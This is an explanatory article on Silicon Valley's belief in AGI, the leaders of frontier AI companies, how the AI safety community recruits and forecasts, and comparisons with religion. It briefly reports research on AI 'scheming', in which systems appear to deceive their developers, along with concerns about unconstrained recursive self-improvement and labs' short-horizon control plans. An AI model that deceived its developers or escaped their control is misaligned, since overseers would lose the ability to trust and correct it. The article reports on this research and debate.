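# Belief in AGI in Silicon Valley and the concentration of power in a few AI leaders

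## The companies, the people and the terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A community of researchers, founders, investors and donors in and around San Francisco holds the unusual belief that AGI will arrive within years, and its members have arranged their careers, money and companies around that belief. A few of them, and some people close to the community, control the technology because they run the frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models.

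The belief in AGI could turn out false while the companies stay rich and powerful, or it could turn out true in a world where hundreds of firms and governments had equivalent systems. The combination of belief and power raises a harder problem, because someone who expects machines to do most of the world's thinking, and also decides how to build them, has both an unusual motive and unusual means. Some of the leaders have noticed this. In early 2025 Time quoted Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, as saying that "probably too much" responsibility rested on people in his position.

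### What the terms mean

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is based on work that somebody would pay for, so a system could prove new theorems and still not meet it. About a year later, *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of the company's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, gave almost the same definition but replaced "highly autonomous" with "automated". The change is small, but autonomy (working without supervision) is the property that most worries people who fear losing control of such systems.

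In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scale with five levels instead of a single threshold. At the lowest level, "Emerging", a system matches an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, according to a summary by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. AGI has no single date of arrival on such a scale, whereas OpenAI's wording implies a threshold that somebody has to declare crossed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has more of a description than a definition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI systems by 2030 to resemble a new country populated by highly intelligent people, Time reported.

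Definitions from outside the companies vary just as much. METR also quotes one from 1997, taken from writing on international security and based on whether a system could replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations. The strictest is probably in Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who reserves "full AGI" for systems that do everything the most capable humans can do with their minds, without help or oversight.

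For years, Microsoft, OpenAI's early backer, stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Willison (2026) traces the changing language of this provision in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report by The Information that the two companies also required the systems to be able to earn early investors around $100 billion or more, presumably so that a court could check whether the condition had been met. The clause appears to have ended on 27 April 2026. Under the terms described in *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and the payments it receives no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress.

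Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that could outperform the best humans in virtually every field. People used the word a great deal in November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic said that an unreleased version of Claude had helped him prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That claim calls for caution because, according to TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem*, producing a proof that humans can read still takes considerable work, and the result has yet to gain wider academic acceptance.

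The reactions show how loosely these terms are used. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", and Elon Musk wrote the same day that it "has arrived" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). Eight days later the Financial Times published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, still treated even AGI as an ambition and conceded that nobody agrees on its definition (summarised in Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*). These men may not disagree much about what current systems can do, but they have no shared test for finding out.

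Kavukcuoglu credited Google's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that each generation would speed up work on the next. But the phrase covers a wide range. Kavukcuoglu described models that help develop later models while people keep oversight. Wang meant something stronger when he wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". People who say the process has begun at some company usually mean the assisted version, and it doesn't follow that the unconstrained one is close.

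The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the hardware can then run or alter the model, and the developer can't recall it. With a closed model, customers send requests to the company's servers, and the company can charge them, monitor them or cut them off. The decision to publish a model is therefore about power as well as engineering. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that the best protection was to have advanced AI "pretty equally distributed", and he pointed to open models as the way to do this.

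### Where the community came from

The ideas are older than the companies. Noah Smith, an economics writer who has lived on and off in the Bay Area for 25 years, traces them on his blog Noahpinion to the Extropians, a group of 1990s futurists who looked to technology to remove the limits on human life and ability. The rationalists descend from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had taken part in the Extropians' mailing list, started the LessWrong forum in 2009, and a community formed there around writing about how to reason well and why superintelligent machines might be dangerous. Effective altruism is a movement whose members direct careers and donations to wherever they calculate these do the most good. Smith considers it largely separate from the rationalists, though it appealed to some of them, shared some of their social circles, and joined the discussion of AI safety after the basic ideas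 were in place.

Smith recalls that San Francisco's tech culture was not always centered on AI. In the 2000s, he writes, its touchstone was the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for freedom of information online, and its great hope was that the internet would dissolve hierarchies. He dates the culture's AI era only from 2022. This is one person's recollection, and Smith calls himself a quasi-outsider.

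The companies developed alongside this community, and each new one was founded partly out of dissatisfaction with an existing one. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. In December 2015 Sam Altman, Musk and others set up OpenAI as a non-profit, in part so that Google would not have AGI to itself. That year Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei worked at Google Brain and then led research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left with colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had broken with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023.

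Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Google and Meta, however, were giant advertising businesses before they took up AGI, and their chief executives did not come to it through rationalism.

### Who runs the frontier companies

| Company | Origin | Leadership in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, chief executive; Greg Brockman, president |
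| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, chair and president |
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president, under Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet |
| Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive; Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence, SpaceX's AI division | 2023, as xAI | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX |

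Two of these rows changed during 2026. In August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) notes that his successor reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive, so the laboratory is now more clearly part of the corporation. Hassabis told staff as he left the post that he believed AGI was close. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX early in the year, and the merged unit was renamed SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). The name soon changed again, and a later Tamil report, Maalaimalar's *கர்சர் என்ற ஏ.ஐ குறியீட்டு தொகுப்பை 'க்ரோக் பில்ட்' என பெயர் மாற்றம்*, calls the division SpaceX Super Intelligence. Microsoft is close to belonging on this list because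 it also trains its own models, under Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who is now chief executive of Microsoft AI.

### Who agrees with whom

People who think AGI is near draw very different conclusions. Some want to build it as fast as possible. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented. Pichai made a milder version of this argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025: "The biggest risk could be missing out." Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that he is haunted by how late the industrial revolution reached the part of the world where he grew up, and that AGI "showing up fast" doesn't worry him. Neither Pichai nor Nadella talks much about superintelligence, and it is debatable whether they believe AGI is near or simply lead companies that can't ignore the possibility.

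Amodei is the clearest example of someone who wants to build carefully. In 2025 he described his decisions as balanced on a knife's edge, because humanity may lose control if he builds too fast and "the authoritarian countries could win" if he builds too slowly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, he promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required and to resist business and political pressure. His position depends heavily on the premise that somebody worse will build AGI if careful people hold back. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Time that AI teams had repeatedly had to skip steps to launch before a competitor, which suggests that a race can make careful people less careful too.

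In its charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, for instance one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But it is hard to know which project qualifies. Just before Anthropic's listing, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe. He answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing" (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

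Those who want to stop do not think care is enough. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for an international ban. Aguirre would build powerful AI tools but not full AGI. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, says that people would lose control of machines at this level by default, and that executives who expect to control superintelligence are "falling prey to wishful thinking". Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, told *Time* that some leaders believe AI is brilliant enough to solve the world's problems, yet doubt that it could escape the constraints they design.

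Individuals don't always stay in one camp. Musk put the chance of "annihilation" by AI at 20% while running a company that builds it, and greeted the news of November 2026 with "Welcome to the Singularity". Altman said at that pre-listing event that "more caution, not less" was warranted. Two weeks later, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he promised that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

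Other people reject the premise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because institutions and work practices change slowly however capable the models are. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna treat AGI as a sales pitch in *The AI Con*, also from 2025. Impressive results in mathematics are evidence against anyone who thought machines incapable of such work, but much weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim is about how quickly a capability changes the world.

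### "True believer"

The phrase "true believer" comes from Eric Hoffer, a San Francisco dockworker who published *The True Believer* in 1951. Hoffer argued that the mass movements of his time, whether communist, fascist or religious, attracted the same kind of frustrated person, who was eager to be rid of an unwanted self and cared little about the content of the doctrine. Calling someone who expects AGI a true believer therefore implies that their belief comes from psychology rather than argument. Many of the people described this way would answer that they changed their minds after looking at the trend in what AI systems can do.

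The label is also used for political attacks. Smith discusses a memo, circulated in the White House in 2026 and obtained by the news site Axios, in which a Trump adviser portrayed effective altruism as fringe and "cultish" and placed Amodei at its foundation. Smith thinks the adviser picked the wrong group, because the concern with AI safety came from the rationalists. Without Hoffer's diagnosis, the phrase can still be of some use in describing anyone who expects AGI within their working life and has arranged a career or money accordingly. Used this way, it leaves open whether they are right or sincere.

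### Three kinds of concentration

OpenAI promised in its charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". But power can be concentrated in several places, and people often fail to distinguish them when arguing about AI leaders.

Anthropic was valued at about $2 trillion when it began trading on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that it raised over $107 billion, including a private placement, and committed to buying nearly $900 billion of computing power. OpenAI's valuation had reached $1.25 trillion that month, according to HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*, and Alphabet planned to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects that year.

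The concentration of decisions depends on who inside a company can commit it to a course of action, and money is a poor guide to that. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10 percent of the company, but WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* gives each of them 3.6 to 3.7 percent of the voting common shares before the listing, or about a quarter in total. Zuckerberg and Wang said on a podcast that Meta Superintelligence Labs grew out of a single phone call between them. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes the result as a bet of more than $100 billion and reports that Meta's finance chief warned failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

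Concentration of capability depends on how many companies can build the best systems and how far ahead the leader is. Brockman expects access to computing power to increasingly decide which companies gain an advantage. If he is right, companies can turn capital into capability fairly directly. But the ranking of the top companies has not been stable. In August 2026, Google's next flagship model was months late and senior researchers were leaving. By the end of November, after four new versions of its Gemini models, Google was again competing closely with OpenAI and Anthropic.

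Counting companies can also overstate how independent they are of one another. Google competes with Anthropic, but it also sells Anthropic computing power and bought shares in its private placement. So did Microsoft and Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry.

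## How belief in AGI is taught and passed on

Most people who expect AGI soon learned that belief from other people. They read the same few books, met believers, and picked up a way of arguing about it. Sociologists would call this an epistemic culture, meaning the shared practices by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. Karin Knorr Cetina, who coined the term in the 1990s, used it to show how differently particle physicists and molecular biologists settle their questions. Every science has such a culture, so having one doesn't make a group wrong, but it matters how newcomers learn the practices and whether outsiders can correct them.

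*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, describes how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. The team began its work at Princeton. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained that they started in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to find out who worked on AI safety. They then examined four channels for the community's ideas: online forums with career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Their main claim, according to an abstract from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, is that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

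*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes the study as an ethnography. That method can show how a belief spreads, but not how many people each channel brings in or how many leave. The study also covers only people who worry about AI's dangers. Others may have come to expect AGI in different ways, such as an engineer through working at Meta or an investor through talking to other investors.

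Ahmed criticizes the community, and her own field has a similar weakness. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the editors of the special issue that carried the study told Hendrix that the issue's contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Earlier reviewers elsewhere had found some of the work too negative or too sweeping.

### Forums and career advice

The first way the belief spreads starts with reading. Ahmed lists a small canon of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues that machines smarter than people could cause human extinction. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which many prominent researchers credit with drawing them in. Most of the people this reading attracts have studied computer science, engineering,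 statistics or mathematics, and some have studied physics or philosophy.

A newcomer moves from the books to the forums, and from there often to 80,000 Hours, a careers site that grew out of effective altruism. The site ranks the world's problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and its job board sorts vacancies by problem. For years AI risk scored very well because almost nobody worked on it. So readers come away believing that AI may be the most important thing to work on, and they find a list of employers on the same site, including, according to Ahmed, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. She also points out that the argument from neglect no longer holds, since the field now has plenty of money.

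People who join the field then have a reason to recruit others. A LessWrong post, *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who brings two similar people into the field has doubled their impact. The post also warns that if everybody followed this advice, nobody would be left to do the research.

### Forecasting

Forecasters turn a vague expectation into a probability that something will happen by a given date. Someone writes a question whose answer will later be known, participants give probabilities, and a scoring rule rewards those who came closest. It is easy to take part. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) invited beginners to compete for a $10,000 pool by forecasting events in American politics, AI, international affairs and culture. Readers of the blog, which is popular with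 rationalists, had suggested all the questions.

A newcomer who keeps practicing forecasting ends up with a "timeline", a personal estimate of when AGI will arrive. The habit is admirable in many ways, because committing to a number means risking being wrong in public, which most pundits never do. But skill at forecasting events like elections, where the result is known within months, is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AGI, where it may take decades to find out who was right.

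Whoever writes the questions also has a good deal of influence. Asking "When will AGI arrive?" assumes that AGI will arrive at a particular time. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, would probably object to the question rather than give a late date.

### Research papers

Research in this community usually starts from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to act on human values. A newcomer takes a small piece of the problem, runs experiments for a few weeks and posts the results, often on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Others comment within days and build on the work, which often isn't peer reviewed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like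 three years elsewhere.

Researchers throughout machine learning post papers before review, but the Alignment Forum's admission rules are peculiar to people who expect AGI. To join, a writer must win "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient. Writers who do well under these rules learn to see AGI as a concrete technical problem that people like them can work on, and they learn whose approval matters.

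Transformer describes some of the drawbacks. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system appears to deceive its developers, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into the animals' signs. They noted that most of the scheming papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a tight-knit community that had already argued that AGI could be near. The critics wanted stricter experiments because they took the risk seriously.

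### Prize competitions

The fourth channel is the most openly financial. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million from Bankman-Fried's fund for work that tested or improved the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. Entrants had three months, but before the deadline FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. A note on the announcement warned that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

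Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, ran a successor contest. It drew 135 submissions on when AI would transform the world and how likely that was to end in catastrophe, according to Schukraft (2023) in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The foundation divided $225,000 among six winning entries, according to the forum's page on the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. It separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a tournament about existential risk, saying it wanted challenges to its own views.

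Entrants could win by arguing that the funder was mistaken, so the prizes were not payment for agreement. But they had to accept the funder's choice of topic, and anyone who spends a month writing several thousand words on when transformative AI will arrive will probably come away thinking that the date matters.

### From forum to fellowship to company

Ahmed and her colleagues open their study with an imagined computer science undergraduate who wants to understand the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums whose discussions persuade her to make a career of reducing AI risk. She takes a job building large language models at a technology company and reads safety research on the same forums in her spare time. Eventually she notices that the community that influenced her big decisions is also shaping how industry, universities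 and governments think about AI.

The student is invented, but real recruits go through these stages. They now usually complete a fellowship or boot camp between the student group and the job. Applications to MATS, a programme that matches early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that the programme is almost as hard to get into as Harvard. A small circle of donors aligned with effective altruism pays for much of this training. Ahmed says a recruit might eventually earn $400,000 working on alignment at Anthropic.

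Money doesn't explain every case. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* interviewed Matthew Khoriaty in autumn 2026, soon after he had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year. He took a fellowship at Pivotal, an AI safety non-profit, for a third of that. Other people take the money without believing in AGI. Ahmed told Hendrix that the Future Fund paid for computer science professors to have a semester free of teaching, and that some of them regarded it as just another grant.

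Each stage makes it harder for believers to change their minds. By the time recruits reach a company, they have met many of their friends through the forum, a donor may have paid for their training, and their skills are most valuable to employers who also expect AGI. None of this shows that they are wrong, and Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed very earnest. But the frontier companies end up hiring people who already think building AGI would be one of the most important events in history.

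### What keeps the belief in place

Many of these people are also friends, partners or housemates. Transformer reports that some researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles live with, date and spend time online with only each other. A typical safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends or partners at a frontier company or in the same office. Someone who comes to doubt that AGI is near may have to say so to a housemate who works on it, or to a friend who decides on grants. Academics also marry each other, and gossip spreads research results quickly.

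Since her student days at Berkeley, Ahmed has met people in effective altruism T-shirts who told her that they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. This suggests that people often join the community before they accept its beliefs. It also means that conference attendance overstates the number of believers.

Shared vocabulary helps believers recognise each other. To be "AGI-pilled" is to have accepted that AGI is coming and that it changes everything. The term refers to the pill in *The Matrix* that reveals the real world. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, popularised "feel the AGI", and The Atlantic reported in 2023 that he had led employees in chanting it at a company party. The word "feel" presents the belief as something a person senses, which makes it hard to refute with an argument.

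"P(doom)" is a person's stated probability that AI will kill everyone. No scoring rule can reward people for a high forecast, because nobody would be alive if it came true. In practice, people use the number partly to show where they stand. A high figure suggests sympathy with Yudkowsky, and a figure near zero suggests an accelerationist or an outsider. Members who give any serious answer show that they consider the question sensible.

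Private demonstrations pass on belief through evidence. In *The Age of AI Has Begun* (2023), Bill Gates recalled that OpenAI had shown him an unreleased model correctly answering 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from a biology exam, and he ranked this among the most revolutionary demonstrations of his life. His reaction was reasonable, and the model did turn out to be impressive. But the company chooses who sees a demonstration and when, and everyone else has to rely on those witnesses until the model is released. Outsiders were in the same position with the November 2026 claim about the Riemann hypothesis, which also rested on an unreleased model. Access to unreleased models also attracts researchers to the companies. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that some people feel their work is less relevant if they can't use the newest models. However,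 some company employees report having little more access than academics.

Ahmed's own explanation emphasises time pressure. In *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she argues that a "spiral of reproduced urgency" sustains the community. Someone who thinks that two years remain will skip peer review and hire people they already know, and both shortcuts reduce contact with anyone who might say there is more time.

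### Three visits in 2026

The journalist Jasmine Sun has gone to the parties and conferences and interviewed researchers at the frontier companies, off the record and for about an hour each. The researchers included friends, acquaintances and strangers. She described the results in June on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, whose job board leads people into the field (*Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026)).

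Sun asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea, and they expected mass job losses within a few years. The host, Qureshi, notes that some researchers think their technology might kill everyone, and build it anyway. Sun heard several reasons for continuing. Many believe that cures for disease and enormous wealth would justify a painful transition. Others are convinced that somebody will build superintelligence regardless, so they think it's better to be involved. Some want a financial stake before the disruption comes, because they fear that people without one will become a "permanent underclass".

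Sun also met influential people who didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge. One told her at a workshop that he was more worried about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still running things. She does not think this view is common in the companies. People probably spoke more frankly under her promise of confidentiality than they would have in an official interview, but readers can't check who said what. She may also have missed employees who avoid such conversations, because she started partly with friends.

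Her account also shows that the community has more than one ranking of status. She says "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, applied to people thought too timid to build anything. Young people gain prestige by founding a company that promises to automate all labour. Doomers and these founders both expect AGI, so a recruit can move from one group to the other without giving up that belief.

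Eli Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble*, attended The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for a few hundred researchers, executives, activists, funders and politicians. The organiser published his account, *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), as a guest post. Pariser leaves many speakers unnamed because much of the event ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. He warns that he saw only a small part of the event.

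He describes a cheerful mood with something close to panic underneath. One panel began from a scenario in which AI agents would write most of the code at a company early in 2027, run most of the experiments by mid-year and set the research agenda by the end of the year. Most people he spoke with seemed to accept this timeline, and thought the cycle would begin in three to six months unless something changed. A friend at a major company had listened to a rival's plan for keeping its models under control and thought it was basically the same as his own employer's. Both plans covered about 14 months, and he said nobody had a reasonable plan for what came after.

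Marketplace had the easiest access, since its reporter found a public listing for a picnic about slowing AI down. The organiser chose a San Francisco park that lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and a couple of dozen people came. Several spoke under their own names, which makes this the easiest of the three accounts to check, though the event naturally attracted people who already wanted to slow AI down.

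Everyone the reporter spoke to was rearranging their life. One woman was reconsidering a doctorate. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, said that he now crosses the road in front of oncoming cars. He reasoned that if he doesn't have many years left anyway, saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit. Such choices are hard to dismiss as a pose or a sales pitch. They also show that once someone accepts a probability, it can affect even everyday decisions.

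All three observers went where people gather to talk about AGI. That's a sensible way to learn what believers think, but it doesn't reliably show how many employees of the frontier companies are believers. A random sample of staff would be far more useful for that.

### How closed is the community?

The best numbers on insularity come from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They compared AI safety with AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies present harms such as biased hiring software. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers in either field from 102,329 presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written papers together, without including citations.

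| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Co-author ties that stay within one field | 83.1% |
| The same, for safety researchers' ties | 73.5% |
| The same, for ethics researchers' ties | 68.2% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% (21.5% expected by chance) |
| Authors with at least two papers whose work mixes both fields | 51.0% |

The first row, which puts 83% of ties inside the two camps, has attracted the attention, but it is hard to reconcile with the last row, where half of the regular authors belong to neither camp. The 83% figure probably depends on how the calculation treats those mixed authors. The gap in the five-step test is real but modest. Roytburg and Miller also acknowledge that people can read each other's work without writing a paper together.

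A bigger problem with using this study to measure the AGI community is that Roytburg and Miller counted only conference publications. They left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the community's research first appears, so the safety researchers in their network are those who publish in mainstream venues. The study may well understate how isolated the forums are, and it does not measure belief in AGI.

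Expertise in machine learning doesn't by itself lead people to believe in AGI. The Atlantic reported that over a quarter of 115 researchers asked informally at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences, did not know what the letters AGI stand for. At The Curve, by contrast, people discussed whether AGI was months or years away. The NeurIPS researchers were not a proper sample, and some may have known the idea under another name.

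*Whose Safety?* (2026) calls the community "dynamic, yet insular", with its own terms and sources, and objects that the companies wrote their safety rules internally rather than through any democratic process. The outlet Transformer warns that when funders and researchers live and work in the same handful of buildings, a few ideas can come to dominate the field's priorities, and groupthink can be mistaken for truth. Another Transformer article, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, faults the community for sounding the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn public fear into political action.

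Members can reasonably reply that they argue constantly and in the open. Krueger made one of the sharper complaints on LessWrong itself in 2023, when he listed the reasons colleagues gave him for not publishing in ordinary venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Coefficient Giving, which pays for much of the field, is also the main funder of Transformer. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with experts who were asked to give their own views rather than defer to others, found them more divided than outsiders might suppose. At the picnic, one guest called safety an engineering problem, and Callender told her he strongly disagreed. At The Curve, two debaters agreed that AI needed pacing, but one wanted urgent legislation and the other wanted to rely mainly on liability and insurance.

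The reply rebuts the charge that members all think alike about the danger or the remedy, but it is weaker against the charge that they all believe in AGI. Even Toner, who gave one of the more cautious estimates Pariser heard, put a basic form of superintelligence perhaps five to ten years away. Someone who thinks AGI is a confused idea would have had little to debate in either place. This agreement could come from social pressure or from everyone having looked at the same evidence, and watching the community can't settle which.

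Belief in AGI may become easier to test as predicted dates arrive. In her 2024 interview with Overthink, Ahmed wondered what people who predicted AGI within three to five years would say once that time was up. The first of those deadlines falls in 2027.

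## Whether the belief works like a religion

Many critics doubt that a missed deadline would change believers' minds, because they think belief in AGI is a faith rather than a forecast. Scholars and journalists have compared AI enthusiasm with religion for almost twenty years. Some compared texts, some traced the history of ideas and some interviewed people at the companies, so their evidence supports rather different conclusions.

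### The main versions

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the first detailed comparison in a 2008 article and his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers saw a world split between good and evil, felt like strangers in it, and expected a new world where the faithful would live in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil contrasted powerful minds with the weak bodies that hold them back, and expected people to escape by copying their minds into machines. In their account, technological evolution guarantees this outcome, as God does in the apocalypses. The parallels are close, but Geraci mainly studied books for a general audience, written before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

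The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a historical argument. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies that, in their view, drive the race to AGI. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* goes through them in roughly the order in which they arose:

| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the body, the mind and the lifespan |
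| Extropianism | A 1990s form of transhumanism, whose members discussed AI, mind uploading and life on other planets |
| Singularitarianism | The "singularity", when AI overtakes human intelligence, would be good, and people should help bring it about |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans will merge with technology and so fulfil most of what religions have promised |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better and apply this to the biggest questions |
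| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority |

Some of these ideas go far beyond ordinary engineering. In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a leading cosmist, promised "spacetime engineering", according to an online explainer from Globaia. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to eugenics, partly because Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a eugenicist. Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion" with its own versions of immortality, paradise and final judgment. Torres grew up evangelical, became a transhumanist and now identifies as an "ardent apostate", and so has both inside knowledge and a strong motive to condemn these beliefs.

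The best evidence for the bundle is that only a few people carried these ideas into the companies. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as a book title. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people at OpenAI interested in AGI and was critical in the decision to start the company.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to being grouped with Andreessen. Brennan thinks Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. Torres answers that these are disputes within a family, since both camps want to settle the galaxy.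 Some rationalists and accelerationists may want that, but the description doesn't fit Zuckerberg or Pichai very well. Shared intellectual ancestry is also weak evidence of what an engineer hired last year believes.

For *Empire of AI* (2025), her book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao interviewed around 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI employees. She describes a quasi-religious movement divided into "boomers", who expect AGI to bring abundance, and "doomers", who expect it to bring ruin. She told TechCrunch that some people's voices shook with the fervour of their belief. This is good evidence that they were sincere, and it counts against the theory that AGI is only a sales pitch. But it doesn't show where their conviction came from, because an epidemiologist alarmed by the evidence in February 2020 might have sounded much the same.

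Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, looks for doctrines and forms of worship. Greg Epstein is a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, and he has three main examples:

- Way of the Future was a church founded by the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski, who told the American tax authorities that its members would worship a "Godhead" based on AI. He closed it in 2021 and announced a revival two years later, claiming a couple of thousand participants.
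- Roko's Basilisk is a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future superintelligence tortures everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and said that it had psychologically harmed some readers.
- Mormon transhumanists combine the two faiths openly. Their leading theologian, Lincoln Cannon, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity are "the same thing" in his mind.

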